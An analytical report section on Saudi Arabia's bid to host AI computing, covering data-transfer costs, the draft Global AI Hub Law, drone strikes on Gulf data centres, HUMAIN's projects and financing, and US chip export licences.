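Groq's Jonathan Ross makes the best argument that foreigners will send computing work to Saudi Arabia. He says data is cheaper to move over long distances than electricity, so computers should go where there is spare energy and the data should be sent to them. Ross had chips to sell to the Kingdom, but that doesn't affect whether his argument is sound.

The arithmetic supports his argument, at least for text. A million tokens of English is about 4 megabytes. Even at 10 cents a gigabyte, a high estimate, sending that much costs 0.04 cents, compared with the 11 cents Alswaha quoted for producing it. Video and large training datasets cost more to send, but a training dataset has to be sent only once.

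Network delay is a smaller problem than it sounds. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond. Riyadh is roughly 2,800 km from Mumbai and 4,300 km from Frankfurt, so the shortest possible round trips are 28 and 43 milliseconds. Real cables take longer routes, and the equipment along the way adds more delay, but someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer still wouldn't notice. The delay could matter for a trading system or a game, but those can run near their users.

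Alswaha's point about linking East and West has some merit. A Saudi data center could serve Europe, South Asia and East Africa with tolerable delays, which is hard to do from Texas. But many cables between Europe and Asia pass through the Red Sea, where cuts near Jeddah slowed Microsoft's cloud traffic in September 2025. Microsoft now plans more undersea and overland cables in the Gulf for backup (Warner, 2026, *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf*).

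Law is a bigger obstacle than distance. A European hospital or an Asian ministry may be unwilling, or not allowed, to put its data under Saudi jurisdiction. The Saudi answer is the Global AI Hub Law, which the communications regulator published as a draft for consultation in April 2025. It would let foreign data sit in the Kingdom under foreign law, in three kinds of hub:

- In a private hub, a foreign government has a data center for its own exclusive use, under a treaty-like agreement with Saudi Arabia. Its own law applies there and the site has some of the protections of an embassy.
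- In an extended hub, a company operates the data center, and the law of the foreign country applies to it under agreements with the Saudi authorities and that country.
- In a virtual hub, a provider in Saudi Arabia hosts customers' data under the law of an approved foreign state. That state's courts can issue orders about the data, and the Saudi authorities help to carry them out.

The virtual hub matters most for exports because ordinary companies could use it without their government taking over a building. It would also be the hardest to trust, because its customers would rely on Saudi courts and officials to respect another country's law, even when doing so is inconvenient. In a private hub, the foreign government controls the site.

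The consultation text gives customers no rights. Those would have to come from an enacted law and, for the private and extended hubs, from agreements with particular countries as well. If a country requires its hospitals to keep records at home, a Saudi promise to apply that country's law doesn't remove the requirement. Saudi Arabia's own data-residency rules help explain why AWS and Microsoft are building there, but the more countries adopt similar rules, the less foreign work Saudi Arabia can attract.

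### The Iranian strikes

In March 2026, early in the Iran war, Iranian drones struck AWS data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. Six months later, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones. Haranas reports that damage to several zones had left the Bahrain region effectively offline. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* adds that AWS gave no timeline for recovery and that the UAE was considering putting data centers underground.

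Availability zones protect against accidents, which usually happen in one place at a time. This partly worked in the UAE because customers who had copied their data to another zone could still have a copy. In Bahrain an attacker hit several zones, and the separation customers had paid for was not enough.

These losses occurred outside Saudi Arabia, but its data centers share some of the risk. Google's region and Microsoft's new one are both in the Dammam area, about 50 km from Bahrain. Microsoft's region also has no paired region, a second one to which customers would normally copy their data. A Saudi agency that has to keep its data in the country therefore can't use another Azure region as a distant backup. Oracle's customers can keep a distant backup in the country, since Jeddah is about 1,200 km from Dammam. AWS has told the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat that its region will be in Riyadh,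 which is far enough inland to give air defenses more time, though long-range drones can reach it.

The Gulf states had offered technology companies stability along with energy and capital, and the strikes made that offer less attractive. The main evidence that the region still appeals to these companies is that they have kept committing to it. AWS confirmed its December opening in Riyadh two weeks before it gave up on the lost UAE data. Later in September, Microsoft announced more than $10 billion of investment by 2030 in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait, according to Arab News' *Microsoft plans to invest over $10bn in the Gulf* (2026). Warner calls this a vote of confidence in the region but notes that it is a tiny share of global AI spending.

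The AWS decision is weaker evidence than Microsoft's plan. By March AWS was two years into its project, and a company that has already spent most of the money will often finish even if it wouldn't start again. Microsoft's plan came after the strikes. But its stated purpose is partly to make the region's digital systems more resilient, and the total covers four countries, so it doesn't show how much Microsoft would add in Saudi Arabia.

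Both decisions also make sense if the companies are thinking only of local customers. A Saudi bank that must keep its data in the Kingdom will need a data center there even during a war. A foreign AI company doesn't have to keep its data there. Moving data is cheap, which makes exports possible but also makes it easy for the company to send its work somewhere safer. The war should therefore hurt exported computing more than the cloud regions that AWS and Microsoft are opening.

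Exported AI work has one advantage in a war, because a company can keep copies of a finished model in several countries and redirect requests if one site fails, so it need not lose anything irreplaceable. But a data center's owner still has to insure the chips and other computing equipment or bear the risk of losing them. A 100 MW AI data center holds about $3 billion of this equipment, at the roughly $30,000 per kilowatt implied by Epoch AI's estimates.

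## Capital: Project Transcendence, HUMAIN and the supply of chips

A 100 MW AI data center costs about $4 billion, including its computing equipment. Reaching 3 GW by 2030 would therefore cost roughly $120 billion, and would require American permission to import most of the chips.

### Project Transcendence

The largest sum linked to Saudi AI is the $50 billion to $100 billion reportedly planned for Project Transcendence, a state-backed AI company. *Saudi Arabia plans $100 billion AI powerhouse to rival UAE tech hub*, a November 2024 Bloomberg article by Nair, Martin and Ludlow, described the plan, citing anonymous sources. The company would spend the money on data centers, startups and other infrastructure, recruit talent from abroad, and press foreign technology companies to put resources into the country. Its structure would resemble that of Alat, the PIF's manufacturing company. Officials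 wanted a national champion at least as big as G42, the AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi.

Rumors about the project had circulated a week earlier at the Future Investment Initiative, a Riyadh investment conference, according to Middle East AI News' *Saudi government plans $100 billion AI and data infrastructure group*, but nobody announced it there. The PIF did announce the Google hub near Dammam, which Bloomberg's sources called a possible starting point for the larger plan. The government did not immediately comment to Bloomberg. Neither the PIF nor Alswaha appears to have confirmed the project since, by name or by size.

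Six months later the PIF launched HUMAIN, which does much of what Bloomberg's sources had described. Public records don't show whether HUMAIN is Transcendence under a new name or a smaller plan that replaced it. The cash that HUMAIN's owners and lenders have disclosed comes to a few billion dollars, so the $100 billion shouldn't count as money Saudi Arabia has set aside for AI.

### HUMAIN and its owners

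Tareq Amin is HUMAIN's chief executive. The company builds data centers, rents out computing, develops AI models (chiefly ALLaM, an Arabic language model) and sells AI products. The products include a chatbot and a line of computers, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). In August 2026 HUMAIN and the American chipmaker AMD launched a ready-made system for Saudi businesses new to AI. Arab News' *Humain, AMD Launch ‘AI in a Box’ to expand enterprise AI access* (2026) describes the system as a way to avoid investing in very large infrastructure.

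In early November 2026 Aramco completed its purchase of 49 percent of HUMAIN, and the PIF kept 51 percent. Aramco is contributing $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with AI, computing and digital assets, according to Abdel Azim (2026) in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*. The preliminary agreement covered Aramco's digital subsidiary and its data center of 19,000 Groq chips, according to Middle East AI News' *Aramco to merge AI assets with HUMAIN*. The sale gave HUMAIN a second rich owner, but the Saudi state controls both Aramco and the PIF.

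Hancock (2026) reported in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* that HUMAIN was aiming in September 2026 for 1.9 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. Two months later, its owners gave the 2030 target as 3 GW. A change of definition could explain much of the increase, since 1.9 GW of computers would draw about 2.7 GW with cooling and other overheads at a PUE of 1.4. But 3 GW is also the ministry's target for the whole country, so either HUMAIN expects to build nearly all of it, or the company and the ministry are counting some of the same projects by other developers.

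The PIF controls HUMAIN, while Alswaha's ministry, MCIT, supports anyone who wants to build data centers. MCIT says its AI Office is the single point of contact for investors and helps them with land, permits and power. The office also forwards state loan applications to the National Infrastructure Fund (Infra), whose chairman is the economy minister, Faisal Alibrahim.

Alswaha's own role has been closer to sales, such as looking for tenants in Silicon Valley. After Musk and Huang announced their projects in Washington, he called the projects a concrete step toward a future of advanced computing and international partnerships, according to the paraphrase in MCIT's *Elon Musk and Jensen Huang Announce Supercomputing Projects and Advanced Technologies* (2025).

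### What HUMAIN has announced and what it is building

| Project | Announced size | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Groq inference center, Dammam | 19,000 chips | Running |
| Nvidia expansion, first phase | 14 MW | Deployment due to begin by the end of 2026 |
| Nvidia expansion, second phase | 70 MW | Due in mid-2027, subject to final agreements |
| NEOM campus with DataVolt | 100 MW of a 360 MW first phase | Under construction |
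| Contract with Al Moammar Information Systems | 250 MW | Contract in place |
| Al-Saad site, Riyadh | 100 MW, with an option for 200 MW | Out to tender in October |
| AI Zone with AWS | Up to 50 MW by 2028 | Planned |
| Data center with xAI | 500 MW | Announced |
| Joint venture with AMD and Cisco | Up to 1 GW by 2030 | Target |

These rows can't be added together, because some describe buildings and others describe chips that may go into those buildings. The largest projects are the least advanced.

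The xAI project is the clearest example. Musk announced it in November 2025, and xAI has since become part of SpaceX. A year later, Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, still described the project in the future tense, and there seems to be no public report that construction has started.

AWS and HUMAIN announced about $5 billion for the AI Zone, but at $40 million per megawatt for buildings and equipment, 50 MW should cost about $2 billion. Either the partners plan to go well beyond 50 MW after 2028, or the $5 billion covers much besides the data center.

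Nebius, a Dutch company that rents out AI computing, is a customer of HUMAIN and DataVolt at NEOM, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that Nebius could take up to 50 MW, with the first capacity arriving in the last quarter of 2027. Because Nebius resells computing, whether the machines stay in use depends on customers it has yet to find or name.

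The construction budgets are all close to $10 million per megawatt. Martin puts DataVolt's data center at $1 billion, and MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) gives the same estimate for Al-Saad, whose tender covers engineering, procurement and construction. The Al Moammar contract, at more than 8.77 billion riyals ($2.3 billion) for 250 MW, is slightly lower per megawatt. These budgets cover a building with power and cooling, and HUMAIN or its tenants still have to pay about three times as much for the computers.

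The 84 MW expansion that HUMAIN and Nvidia announced in October 2026 includes about 27,000 chips. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) lists 6,000 in the first phase and 21,000 of a newer generation, Vera Rubin, in the second. The second phase would provide 20 MW for HUMAIN's own cloud and 50 MW for an American customer that The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) does not name. HUMAIN didn't say whether the 84 MW adds to its earlier Nvidia plans or is part of them.

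### American chips need American licenses

Nvidia can't ship its best chips to Saudi Arabia without permission from the US government. On 19 November 2025, the day of Alswaha's session with Musk and Huang, the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed HUMAIN and G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, provided they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Reuters, on the radio station KFGO's site, put the value of 35,000 of these chips at about $1 billion.

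HUMAIN had said earlier that day that it planned to buy 600,000 chips. The approval covers 6 percent of that, though the comparison is slightly unfair because the plan ran over three years and included data centers in the United States, where HUMAIN would need no export license.

The approval looks small when measured in megawatts. Nvidia's first phase uses 14 MW for 6,000 chips, or about 2.3 kW each. At that rate, the 35,000 approved chips would use about 80 MW, less than a sixth of the xAI project and under 3 percent of HUMAIN's 2030 target.

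HUMAIN may already be close to the limit. Its first Nvidia plan, from May 2025, was for a supercomputer with 18,000 GB300s. The 21,000 Vera Rubin chips bring the total to 39,000, or 45,000 if the 6,000 chips in between were not part of the original order. A newer chip may also count as more than one GB300 toward the limit. The American customer might use its own license for its share, which would leave HUMAIN under the limit for now. There seems to be no public record of how many chips have arrived.

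American officials worry that chips sold to the Gulf will be resold to China, or that Chinese companies will rent them there. On the day of the approval, the Commerce Department responded that selling to the Gulf would promote American dominance in AI and that the department would monitor compliance. The approval was a clear break with the Biden administration's restrictions, as Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN* points out.

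A year later the department tightened the rules on renting. BIS (2026), its export control bureau, said it wanted to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the restrictions. Under the new rule, advanced chips need a license if they go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The rule also restores earlier license requirements for several groups of countries, one of which has long included Saudi Arabia.

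This complicates Alswaha's picture of the Kingdom as a link between East and West. A Saudi data center with Nvidia chips can serve a bank in Frankfurt or Mumbai, but it would need approval from US officials to sell much computing to Tencent. Chinese companies could bring Chinese chips instead, but HUMAIN would take a risk by hosting them, since its supply of American chips depends on the same officials.

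Saudi Arabia has responded to these concerns mostly by tying HUMAIN more closely to the United States. The two governments launched an AI partnership alongside the Washington announcements, and HUMAIN has signed up many American firms as partners. Mohammed Soliman, an analyst at the advisory firm McLarty Associates, told Hancock in September that HUMAIN was seeking outside investors partly to prepare for better export terms. The UAE already has such terms under a new status that lets G42 buy advanced chips without a license until 2027. Saudi Arabia doesn't have that status yet, which could matter more than the price of electricity to a company choosing between Riyadh and Abu Dhabi.

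Congress could make it harder for HUMAIN to get chips. In November, leaders of both parties wanted chip controls in the annual defense bill, and Hancock lists three bills that lawmakers hoped to fold into it: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. Supporters gained a new argument when Huang resigned from Nvidia over personal conduct that included an affair with a suspected Chinese spy. Nvidia reinstated him within two weeks, and he disputes the spying allegation. The episode doesn't directly concern HUMAIN, but it gives officials a reason to scrutinize every large foreign order.

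### Who pays the $130 billion?

The ministry labels the $130 billion in its catalogue both "cumulative CAPEX funding" and an "investment opportunity". The first label suggests that someone has promised the money, but the ministry names no funders. The figure is probably what it hopes investors will put in, as the second label implies.

The whole sum is about a seventh of the PIF's assets, which Hancock puts at $900 billion. But much of a sovereign fund's wealth is in companies and projects that it can't sell quickly, and the PIF also needs cash for other commitments. Nair and colleagues noted in 2024 that NEOM was facing cutbacks while the government projected years of budget deficits. Kurt Davis Jr of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that the PIF has said explicitly that its companies must rely less on the state. The PIF's strategy for 2026 to 2030 also gives private investors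 a larger role.

The largest disclosed payment to HUMAIN is $2.6 billion from Aramco. At the catalogue's implied cost of $43 million per megawatt, that would pay for about 60 MW, or about 240 MW if HUMAIN could borrow three dollars for every dollar of its own.

HUMAIN has started to borrow, so far from the state. In November 2026 Infra agreed to lend it up to $667 million, under a January framework for as much as $1.2 billion and 250 MW, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The loans have two parts:

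- Up to $293 million is for chips with a load of about 25 MW. Equipment on that scale costs about $750 million at Epoch AI's prices, so HUMAIN would have to pay for more than half of it some other way.
- Up to $373 million is for substations, transmission lines and grid connections that could serve 1 GW of computers.

Nexithon Technologies calls the second loan a bet that power connections will become scarcer than chips. The $373 million loan is small, at less than 1 percent of the cost of building and equipping 1 GW of data centers. It may not cover the entire grid connection, but HUMAIN can still prepare a very large site without committing to fill it.

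Private money is further off. HUMAIN hopes to raise $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for new data centers. Amin wants to list the company in Riyadh and New York by 2029, but HUMAIN hasn't set a firm date or size for the offering. Davis warned that a listing in 2029 would come midway through construction, with most of the spending still ahead. The firmest private commitment is probably from the data center company AirTrunk, which has signed for an initial $3 billion campus.

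These sums cover less than half of the $130 billion. Aramco's cash, Infra's loans and AirTrunk's campus come to a little over $6 billion, and the pledges from AWS, Google Cloud, Oracle and Microsoft add at most $38 billion. Even if xAI paid the full cost of its 500 MW, roughly $20 billion, more than $60 billion would still have no identified source.

To attract investors, the ministry also cites an expected annual return of 16 to 20 percent on AI data centers. If investors believed that figure for Saudi projects, the state would hardly need to offer long-term loans and incentives negotiated deal by deal.

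### The case for state money, and the risk

State ownership has advantages here. Private lenders usually want tenants before they fund a building, and tenants want power before they sign. The Saudi state can break that deadlock by paying for the grid first. It can also wait years for a return, and it owns a large potential customer, Aramco. Aramco's chief executive, Amin Nasser, says the company has gained $11.3 billion from technology since 2023, a significant part of it from AI. The company plans to run more of that work on HUMAIN's infrastructure. Few startups have a shareholder that can supply cash, a data center and steady demand.

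HUMAIN says it has 200 or more plots, and it loses little by holding them until customers appear, because land and substations keep most of their usefulness for decades. But chips go out of date, and if the computing equipment in a 100 MW center lasts five years, leaving it idle until the market recovers wastes about $600 million a year. A private owner in that position would probably run out of money and stop, but a state company can keep building to meet a national target.

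HUMAIN could also fund some of its own demand. Amin says its planned venture fund, worth $10 billion or more, will invest only in companies that agree to do part of their computing in Saudi data centers or to employ people in the Kingdom. A startup that spends HUMAIN's investment on HUMAIN's machines will show up as a foreign customer, although the money came from Saudi Arabia. In the early years, this would make demand for the data centers look higher than it is, but the arrangement may still pay off if the startups grow and stay.

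Infra's lending rules offer some protection. By the time a loan is final, customers for at least half of a project's capacity must have signed or be in "advanced negotiation", a much looser test than requiring signed contracts. The first 100 MW at NEOM would just pass if Nebius takes its full 50 MW. HUMAIN's 3 GW plan would not, because Nebius, the unnamed American customer and xAI (500 MW) together account for 600 MW, a fifth of the total.
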